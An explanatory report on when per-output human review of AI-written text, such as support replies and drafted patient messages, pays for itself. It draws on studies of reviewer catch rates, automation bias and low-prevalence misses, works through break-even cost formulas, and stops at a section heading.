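# When human review of AI outputs costs too much, and what replaces it

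## What human review does, and why it becomes the expensive part

Human review of AI output means having a person read what a model has produced and decide whether to use it. Companies use it to check large language models, the text-generating programs that now write emails, summarise documents, answer customers and moderate posts. Their text is usually fluent whether or not it is correct, so somebody has to check it. Reviewing a few dozen outputs a day costs little, but reviewing a million a month can cost far more than generating them. A firm then has to decide whether to keep paying for review and, if not, what to replace it with.

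### From request to customer

Suppose a customer asks a shop whether she can still return headphones she bought three weeks ago. The shop's policy allows returns within 14 days, but the model drafts a friendly reply that promises her a refund within 30 days of purchase.

Zendesk's *About auto assist*, a help page from a customer-support software company, explains how one widely sold kind of drafting tool works. The tool draws mainly on procedures that the firm has written for its staff, adds relevant help-centre articles, and uses similar solved cases if it finds neither. In one mode, it then scores the draft, partly on whether the text rests on retrieved knowledge and avoids invented information, and shows the draft only if the score passes a threshold. A support worker approves, edits or dismisses the draft before the customer sees anything, so a worker who knows the 14-day rule can correct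 the promise before it does any harm.

Other systems show customers the model's answer before anyone checks it. *Customer support agent*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows developers how to build an insurance chatbot that works this way. Anthropic advises firms to have people review a sample of conversations afterwards for whether the model understood the request, use a language model to grade relevance at larger scale, and count the cases the chatbot should have escalated to a person but did not. The usual aim is for the chatbot to handle 70 to 80% of inquiries with no human involved. If a chatbot wrongly promises a refund on headphones, a later review can't unsend the message, but it can prompt a correction before the customer posts them back and reveal that the model has the policy wrong for everyone who asks.

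If nobody checks at that stage either, no one discovers the error until the shop refuses the refund and the customer complains. Complaints cost little to collect, but they are a biased sample of the model's errors. A customer wrongly denied a refund may believe the model and give up, and one who receives more than the policy allows has no reason to complain.

### Four jobs in one reading

Per-output review means that a person checks each model output before it takes effect, as a worker does when reading an AI draft before using it. Reading a sample of chatbot conversations afterwards is not per-output review. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe what organisations expect of such reviewers: they approve outputs, decide ambiguous cases, give feedback that improves the tool, and answer for the result. These four duties are easy to confuse because a single reading serves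 them all, but distinguishing them is useful when a firm looks for a substitute, which may perform some of them and not others.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to keep bad replies from reaching the customer. Since nobody knows in advance which replies are bad, a reviewer has to check every one before it is sent.

Review also lets the firm measure its error rate, the share of all outputs that contain a serious error. A serious error is one bad enough to cause a loss to the firm, the recipient or a third party, such as a false promise of a refund. A clumsy sentence does not count. The firm can learn its error rate without reading every output, and it makes little difference whether reviewers read the replies before or after they go out.

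Review also produces corrections. When the worker changes 30 days to 14, the edit records both the mistake and the right answer, and the firm can use it to fix a help article, rewrite the model's instructions or train a later model. Zendesk lets its tool draw on solved cases for new drafts, so good edits can improve later replies. But if a worker approves a wrong reply, the tool could repeat the mistake when it draws on that case.

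The last job of human review is to make someone responsible for the output. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* tells support workers that any replies they send go out "under your name". The software may act alone only when an administrator has approved the action in advance, and the log does not attribute those actions to the worker. They are typically lookups, such as checking a shipping status, or steps that workers regularly accept. Refunds and other changes to data usually still need a person's approval. According to Tate and Yang, the legal reason for involving a person is that software cannot hold duties, so accountability falls on people, most often the organisation that uses the tool and sometimes its developer or whoever supplied faulty data.

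Reviewers are held responsible for material because they are supposed to have read it, but their names can stay on it even when they haven't. Tate and Yang report that overloaded reviewers sometimes let material through because they cannot keep up. Even attentive reviewers miss many errors.

### Why volume changes the arithmetic

Take an invented firm that sends 1,000,000 AI-written support replies a month. One per cent of them contain a serious error. A check takes one minute of a worker's time at $30 an hour and catches 70% of the errors. These numbers are illustrative, but they make the sums easy to follow:

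1,000,000 replies × 1 minute = about 16,700 hours

16,700 hours × $30 = about $500,000 a month

That comes to 50 cents a reply. At 160 working hours a month each, the work takes just over 100 full-time reviewers. They stop 7,000 of the 10,000 serious errors, and the other 3,000 still go out.

The cost of review doesn't depend on the error rate. If a better model halves the number of errors, the firm still pays $500,000 to read a million replies, and each hour of reading finds half as many errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output enters review, says that better accuracy can make matters worse by encouraging people to produce more. Hiring more reviewers lets a firm check more output but doesn't change the cost of each check.

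Writing the replies costs very little by comparison. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's cheapest current model, released in October 2026, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. In an older worked example, Anthropic put the average support conversation at about 3,700 tokens. The new model splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, which raises the average to about 4,800. A conversation then costs between a twentieth and a quarter of a cent, or about $480 to $2,400 per million conversations, depending on how much of the text the model reads and how much it writes. Any extended reasoning before the answer costs extra, while the cost per reply is lower when a conversation contains several replies.

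On those figures, the human check costs roughly 200 to 1,000 times as much as the text, but the ratio depends heavily on the model. For the most complex support work, Anthropic suggests Claude Opus 5.5, which costs 40 times as much per token. The same conversation would then cost between 2 and 10 cents, and checking it would still cost at least five times as much.

Generation is also getting cheaper quickly. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer Willison (2026) points out that the previous Haiku model cost ten times as much per token less than a year earlier. Willison also found that a long prompt used about 1.25 times as many tokens on the new model, so the price of processing the same text fell to about an eighth. The new price matches that of a rival OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that competition is driving prices down. In Willison's most demanding test,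 the model worked on a drawing for more than five minutes at its highest effort setting, at a cost of 3.4 cents. One minute of the reviewer's time at the invented firm costs about 15 times as much.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this divergence. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time and experience. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that users could check in seconds. A support reply is nearly as quick to check, but checking a million of them costs $500,000. Longer work is expensive to check even for a single piece. Tate and Yang describe a 50-page report that takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct,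 and say that the reviewer's share of the total effort has risen from about 20% to more than 80%. They draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so those percentages are better read as impressions than as measurements.

Human wages are only part of the reason that checking is expensive. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measures what it costs an AI agent to fact-check machine-written misinformation. With two low-priced models, generating an article cost about 0.1 cents, and the agent spent more than 20 cents verifying it. Across the whole test, about two-thirds of the checking cost went on web searches, and most of the rest went on reading long inputs and reasoning over the evidence. Refuting a false claim of one sentence takes several documents. Support replies should be easier to check, because the checker can often compare them with a single policy page, but an automated check may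 still cost more than an automated draft.

The firm can limit review to the doubtful replies only if the software indicates which ones they are. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which studies AI tools for regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all the output of a tool with no confidence signal, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work as well cut the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and let through more errors than the tolerance allowed. If the 49% carried over to customer support, which is far from certain, the invented firm would still pay about $245,000 a month. A budget for such a scheme could also be too low if it relies on hindsight. In the paper, estimates by someone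 who already knew which outputs were wrong understated the amount of reading by a factor of about 2.7.

Firms are therefore tempted to stop reviewing outputs. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition makes this rational for the individual firm, which keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. Their result is theoretical, but the example shows the same incentive. Dropping review saves $500,000 a month and sends 7,000 more serious errors to customers, so whether the firm comes out ahead depends on how much the average error costs it.

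### Counting the errors

Any check, human or automated, can err by passing a bad output or flagging a good one. The table applies the example's numbers to 1,000 replies and adds another illustrative assumption, that the reviewer wrongly flags 20 of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious error | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| No serious error | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

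The error rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The catch rate, which technical papers often call recall or sensitivity, is the share of bad outputs that the check detects, here 7 in 10, or 70%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good outputs that the check wrongly flags, here 20 in 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, here 7 in 27, or about 26%.

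Three out of four flags are therefore mistakes, even though the reviewer wrongly flags only one good reply in fifty. Good replies outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 2% of them produces more flags than catching most of the bad ones. If the error rate were 10% and the reviewer performed as before, precision would rise to about 80%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's precision figure without knowing the error rate behind it. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, since a reviewer who approved all 1,000 replies unread would be right 99% of the time.

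In practice, a firm sees only the table's flagged column and any of the three missed errors that lead to complaints. If it counts only the seven real errors its reviewer found, it will estimate its error rate at 0.7% when the true rate is 1%. Even a firm that reviews every output needs a separate measurement of the catch rate to measure its error rate accurately.

### What can take over each job

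Four replacements for human review are in use, and they suit different jobs. An output classifier is a model that scores each output before release so that the firm can block it, rewrite it or send it to a person. It can take over part of the work of stopping errors. An automated monitor is software that scans outputs after release for errors and trends. It can track changes in the error rate and find examples for correction, but it runs too late to stop the outputs it scans. A sampling audit, in which people carefully check a random sample of outputs, can estimate the error rate and supply reliable corrections, but it stops almost no errors. Liability, meaning the laws, contracts and insurance that determine who pays for a loss, can take over the job of making someone responsible.

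Classifiers and monitors are cheap at high volume, but they also draw the sharpest objections. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut, because two models with the same blind spots will agree on the same mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that where a person remains accountable, someone has to verify the automated check as well. A classifier can still be useful even if it misses a good deal, but a firm that replaces its reviewers with one still needs people to read some of what it lets through.

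## How many errors human reviewers catch

The invented firm assumes that its reviewers catch 70% of serious errors. If it drops per-output review, reviewers would no longer catch those errors. In most published tests, people checking AI-written text have caught less than 70% of errors. The test closest to the firm's situation comes from medicine, where more than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages.

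### Physicians checking drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one mistyped a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

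At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed any given error, so the catch rate for each error was 35% or less. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors. Seven to nine physicians sent each flawed draft unchanged, so at least four others edited each draft but left the error in. A firm that treats edits as proof of careful reading will therefore overestimate its reviewers. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

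The study was small, and no real patient depended on the answers. Clinicians also seem to be more selective about drafts in real work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. Errors in discarded drafts don't reach patients, so fewer errors may get through than the simulation suggests. But discarded drafts don't save much work, and usage figures don't measure how many errors remained in the messages clinicians sent.

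Reviewers do better with the source material in front of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests automated checks of AI-written medical notes, but it also collects published results for human reviewers. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, a figure that Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. In another, twelve radiologists had the easier task of finding missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone. They caught 61.8% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so an average can hide reviewers who miss more than half of the errors. Catch rates also depend on what counts as an error, and ten outside clinicians agreed with each other only modestly when they judged whether an automated checker's flags were genuine.

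Longer work is harder to check, and a better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they read a log of the agent's actions. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

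### Automation bias

One reason for these misses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

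Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they made errors on more than half of the mammograms where the AI was wrong. The AI product was invented for the experiment and made more mistakes than a firm would tolerate, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

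Other experiments have found people harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the other 93% is not the share of wrong advice that the experts caught. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful number. In that study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

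These physicians did not defer blindly, but unlike most reviewers, they had the advantage of committing to their own answer before they saw the machine's. A support worker usually reads the finished draft first. Working out each reply independently might protect against automation bias, but it would use up most of the time the AI draft was supposed to save.

Training people to evaluate AI output critically doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. One group could consult unaltered AI recommendations on six cases, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. The second group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the first. The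 course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Effort also affects how many errors reviewers correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. In many drafting tools, approving a reply takes one click, while fixing it means typing. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people also described checking less when the stakes seemed low or time was short. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one of them said. Reviewers are likely to check support replies less for both reasons, because each reply looks unimportant and there is always another in the queue.

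### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than a reviewer would find at work. Biro's physicians faced errors in 22% of drafts, while the invented firm's reviewers find one in every hundred replies. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

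*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The sitting also differed from clinical work in other ways, since the readers knew they were in a study. Even so, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the normal workload.

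At 1% prevalence, these specialists had a catch rate of 70%, the same rate the invented firm assumes for its support staff. They also wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases, ten times the false alarm rate in the firm's example. If the firm's reviewers flagged good replies at that rate, they would hold back about 198,000 of them a month. To flag only 2% of good replies, reviewers may have to accept a catch rate below 70%.

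Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled results from 29 publications to study what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from non-targets, but they wanted more evidence before they reported one. Professionals were not significantly different from novices. The smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be inflated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed more of the misses to lapses of attention.

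All of this evidence comes from people searching images, and judging text may work differently. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people without feedback did the opposite, widening a category to include more cases as real examples became rarer. A support reviewer who rarely sees a false promise might start flagging clumsy sentences. That would waste time, but would not necessarily make the reviewer miss more serious errors.

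Even a perfectly rational reviewer would check less as errors became rarer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error depends on the time spent:

catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the checking time and κ is the average time a reviewer needs to find an error when there is one. If the invented firm's reviewers catch 70% of errors in one minute, κ is about 50 seconds. Cutting the check to 30 seconds would lower the catch rate to about 45%, and extending it to two minutes would raise it to about 91%.

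In Lijo's model, reviewers who know the error rate and choose how long to check miss the same number of errors however good the AI is, until it is good enough not to check at all. Suppose one minute is the right amount of checking for the firm today. If a better AI halved the errors from 10,000 to 5,000, the firm's reviewers would check faster and still miss 3,000, so their catch rate would fall from 70% to 40%. Lijo tested parts of the model, but only on AI reviewers, so it is unclear how closely people follow it.

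### Review in name only

Many rules nevertheless treat the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every legal regime for AI relies on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green also objected that, by assuming people can, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

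*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2024) is probably the best reply. Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but argues that institutions can plan for this, as democracies do with officials, through fixed terms, collective decisions and transparency. Laux answers the claim that oversight must fail, but doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, because an institution that distrusts its reviewers still has to measure what they catch.

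Reviewers can sign off decisions without examining them, as doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly did. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests that Cigna wouldn't pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was refused care.

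Cigna's answer concerns how much harm the rejections did, since a patient who has already had a test may still have to pay for it. It doesn't show that a doctor can assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, the invented firm could review its million replies for about $10,000 a month instead of $500,000, but by Lijo's curve, its reviewers would catch only about 2% of the errors.

### What raises the catch rate

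Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look harder. In visual search experiments, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when forced to wait before answering. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

Showing reviewers the AI's sources can help or mislead them. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the AI's citations supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for its answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. A support worker who sees a link to the returns policy under a draft that promises 30 days for returns may accept the draft without checking. Displaying the policy's sentence about its 14-day limit next to the draft makes the contradiction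 much harder to miss.

Managers can also add test items with known errors to the queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students searching for letters on a screen. In one experiment, the test items raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. In another, they did not improve detection of a type of target that never appeared among the test items. A firm that plants only wrong refund periods should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting wrong safety advice.

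The method has drawbacks. Becker and colleagues added one test item for every three real ones, which would raise the invented firm's review bill by a third. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. But the firm also needs a separate measure of its catch rate, and it can get one with far fewer planted errors.

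Tate and Yang argue that organisations must also give reviewers the authority to overturn the AI's output and a budget for the hours this takes. They warn that overworked experts may leave and that the junior staff who replace them may trust the AI more and approve its work faster. They do not estimate how much the share of errors caught depends on authority or staffing.

### A range for planning

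A defensible estimate is that people checking AI-written text catch 25% to 70% of errors. The physicians in Biro's study caught a quarter to a third, and clinicians with the source beside them caught about half. The text studies alone don't justify a figure as high as 70%, which is based on mammogram readers, who were specialists looking for one disease. Some individuals do better, but a firm that employs 100 reviewers can't count on hiring only the best.

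The 70% in the example is therefore at the top of the range. Support staff might reach it, because they can often compare a reply with a single policy page, but the firm should test them with planted errors before relying on that figure. At 30%, they would stop 3,000 serious errors a month instead of 7,000, at the same cost of $500,000, so dropping review would send only 3,000 more errors to customers each month.

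## Calculating whether review pays for itself

At a 70% catch rate, the invented firm's per-output review stops 7,000 serious errors a month for $500,000, or about $71 each. Review saves the firm money only if the average error would have cost it more than that.

### The break-even rule

The same reasoning applies to a single output. A check prevents a loss only if the output contains a serious error and the reviewer notices it, so review pays when:

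error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of a check

Rearranging gives the loss at which the firm breaks even:

break-even loss = cost of a check ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

The invented firm's break-even loss is $0.50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.70), or about $71. This figure is sensitive to the catch rate. If the reviewers caught only 30% of errors, roughly the rate for the physicians who checked drafted messages, the break-even loss would be about $167.

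Manufacturers have used a version of this rule for decades. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains the one that the statistician W. E. Deming proposed in 1986. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is higher than the result, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is lower, none. The formula has no catch rate, so it assumes that inspection finds every defect. On that assumption, the invented firm's break-even loss would be $50. Baudin finds no fault with the logic but warns that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. A support firm has the same difficulty. It can easily price a refund it didn't owe, but not the business it loses through errors, because customers who leave rarely explain why.

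The rule tests whether a particular check pays for itself, but a shorter check might do better. Suppose an error costs the firm $60, too little to justify a one-minute check. On Lijo's curve, which relates checking time to the catch rate, an 18-second check would catch about 30% of errors. It would save 18 cents a reply and cost 15 cents. The 3-cent margin would disappear if reviewers needed a few more seconds to open each reply.

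### Delay and good replies held back

So far, the calculation includes only the cost of the reviewer's time, but review also makes customers wait and holds back some good replies. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compares language models by putting dollar prices on errors, delays and unanswered queries. The price of error is the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake, and the other two prices are defined in the same way. These prices vary widely. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a minute's delay in medical note-taking might cost a hospital $1, whereas an online shop can lose customers if its search engine is a tenth of a second slower.

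With these costs included, review pays when:

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of a check + cost of delay + (share of outputs wrongly held back × cost of each)

Suppose that waiting for review leads one customer in 1,000 to cancel an order worth $60 in profit. This costs the firm an average of 6 cents a reply. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly flag 2% of good replies, and that a colleague spends four minutes clearing each one, at a cost of $2. This adds 4 cents a reply. The full cost of a check is then 60 cents, and the break-even loss rises from $71 to $86. If reviewers wrongly flagged 20% of good replies, as the mammogram readers did with healthy cases, the break-even loss would be $137.

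Someone also has to fix the errors that reviewers catch. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that a worker who finds an AI error redoes the task, which takes effort and may fail. If rewriting a bad reply costs $2 and works 95% of the time, the firm's break-even loss rises again, from $86 to about $92.

### Three cases

The table leaves out these extra costs. It compares the support reply with an email that a worker paid $30 an hour checks in 20 seconds, and with a summary that a specialist paid $60 an hour checks against its source in five minutes. All the figures are illustrative.

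| Output | Cost of a check | Error rate | Catch rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support reply | $0.50 | 1% | 70% | $71 |
| Email | $0.17 | 0.5% | 50% | $67 |
| Summary | $5.00 | 2% | 70% | $357 |

One minute is a reasonable guess for the time it takes to review the support reply. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing a model's response before they evaluated it, or 55 seconds if the model had first asked them clarifying questions. The firm's break-even loss would be $96 at 81 seconds and $65 at 55 seconds.

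Checking the email costs a third as much as checking the support reply, but it also finds about a third as many errors, so the two break-even losses are close. The 50% catch rate for the email may be too high for a 20-second check. If catch rate varies with time as it does for the support reviewers, the check would catch only 33% of errors, and the break-even loss would rise to about $100.

Five minutes may be too short to review the summary if the source is long. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated patient record. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, summarised it in 16 seconds. If the specialist had to read a record of that length in full, the break-even loss would be about $510.

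A summary also has to save more time than it takes to check. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians who received AI summaries cut their chart review from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit. A five-minute check would take more than 16 times the 18 seconds saved, so the clinicians would do better to read the chart themselves. Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether summaries save time. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* found no statistically significant time saving, yet 87.5% of the physicians thought the summaries would make them faster.

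### Why a better model weakens the case

If a better model cut the firm's error rate to 0.1%, the break-even loss would rise to about $714, because each check would cost the same but reviewers would catch fewer errors.

Dropping review at that point can still let more errors reach customers than before. Suppose each error costs the firm $100. At the original error rate, review prevents losses of $700,000 a month and costs $500,000, so it is worth keeping. If the firm then adopts the better model and uses it for ten times as many replies, ten million replies at a 0.1% error rate still contain 10,000 errors. Review would still prevent $700,000 of losses, but it would cost $5 million, so the firm has good reason to stop. All 10,000 errors then reach customers, compared with 3,000 before. The total harm more than triples, even though a customer's chance of receiving a bad reply falls from 0.3%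 to 0.1%.

Automated checks have the same problem when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for verifying citations, concludes that checking citations with a language model is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, such as those where errors are common or where people later filter out the false alarms.

The firm could also buy a better model instead of paying for review. At the prices given earlier, a top model might add up to 10 cents a reply, even if every reply cost as much as a whole conversation. If that model halved the error rate, the firm would prevent 5,000 errors a month for at most $100,000, or $20 each, compared with $71 for review. Halving is only a guess, which the firm should test on its own replies. But Zellinger and Thomson found a similar pattern on difficult mathematics problems, where slower and more expensive reasoning models were the better buy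 once a mistake cost more than one cent, or more than $10 if each minute of delay also cost $10.

### When checking costs more than the budget

Catalini and colleagues model what happens across an economy when many tasks are cheap to automate but expensive to check. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate: c_A = H ÷ (K_C × (A + K_IP))

cost to verify: c_H = w × t_fb ÷ S_nm

In the first formula, H is the complexity of the task, K_C is computing power, and A and K_IP are public and privately held knowledge. In the second, w is the wage, S_nm is human experience, and t_fb is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost because whoever approved the output is responsible for it in the meantime. Experienced people check faster but charge more,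 so expert checking can cost more if pay rises faster than speed.

A firm automates a task when c_A is less than w, the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to verify the result when c_H is less than B, its verification budget, which is the most it is willing to pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones:

| | Checking is affordable (c_H < B) | Checking is unaffordable (c_H ≥ B) |
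|---|---|---|
| Automating is cheap (c_A < w) | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Automating is expensive (c_A ≥ w) | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm gains by using AI but can't afford to check the AI's output. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow, because computing power increases faster than human experience. They add that automating junior work removes the practice people need to learn how to check. They consider some form of sampling inevitable, because people can't check output as fast as AI produces it.

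This is a theoretical model. Its conclusions follow from assumed relationships, and its core version takes wages and the verification budget as given.

The break-even rule is one way to calculate that budget, B. A firm should pay no more for a check than error rate × catch rate × loss per error. If an error costs the invented firm $100, B is 70 cents and the 50-cent check pays for itself. If an error costs $50, B is 35 cents, which is less than the price of the check, and the same replies fall into the Runaway Risk Zone.

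A task can enter the Runaway Risk Zone because the AI has become more reliable, so the zone's name doesn't always fit. With a $100 loss, for example, a tenfold improvement in the model cuts B from 70 cents to 7 cents. The name fits better when B is low because other people bear the losses.

### Whether checking has to stay expensive

Catalini and colleagues allow the cost of checking AI work to fall when better tools reveal errors sooner, although MIT Sloan's press release about their model, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), calls the time a person takes to check it "fixed by biology". They also note that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find. Fahn and Li, two economists at the University of Hong Kong, give the example of Lean, software that verifies proofs mechanically. They argue that most work in organisations, including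 strategy and policy analysis, has no equivalent test because it depends on judgement.

Software can check some parts of a support reply more easily than others. It can compare a promised return period with the shop's policy very cheaply. In *HALLMARK*, rule-based citation checkers cost a fraction of a cent per entry, about a hundredth of the cost of using a language model. It is harder to write a rule that detects a reply based on a misunderstanding of the customer's question. Cheap tests also make it harder to justify human review of what remains. If software removed half of the invented firm's serious errors first, the error rate in the replies left for reviewers would be 0.5%, and the break-even loss would double to $143.

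Better displays can speed up human review. *U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that helps people decide which uncertain statements in a long answer to verify. Each check took an average of 2.65 minutes with the tool, compared with 3.52 minutes with simpler confidence cues. A similar time saving would lower the summary's break-even loss from $357 to about $270. But the tool mainly helped people organise their checks and did little to improve their reasoning about whether a statement was correct.

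Zhang, Hwang and Nam (*HANSEL*, 2026) studied logs of AI agents that carry out tasks on the web and found that only about a quarter of the recorded steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the relevant pages and shows them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and searches. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time spent on tasks that participants completed correctly. But it missed about 14% of the relevant pages, and a reviewer who relied on it could overlook an error there.

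A faster check is no better value if it catches proportionally fewer errors. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that makes a model highlight the facts behind its answer. When 63 students judged whether answers were correct, the highlights cut their average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72% to 55%. If reviewers are paid $30 an hour and 1% of answers are wrong, review pays for itself only when a missed error would cost more than about $72, with or without the highlights.

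In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a tool that matched each claim in an AI answer with evidence from the source papers. The tool lowered their trust in the answers but didn't change how they edited them, partly because they were short of time.

Clarifying questions, uncertainty flags and highlights each cut checking time by a quarter to a third, so the cost of checking can fall. But the cost of generating text is falling much faster, as Anthropic's prices show. Catalini and colleagues are probably right that the gap between the two costs will widen wherever a person still has to judge the output, but their conclusion applies much less to errors that a simple test can find.

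### Why workers check less than the firm wants

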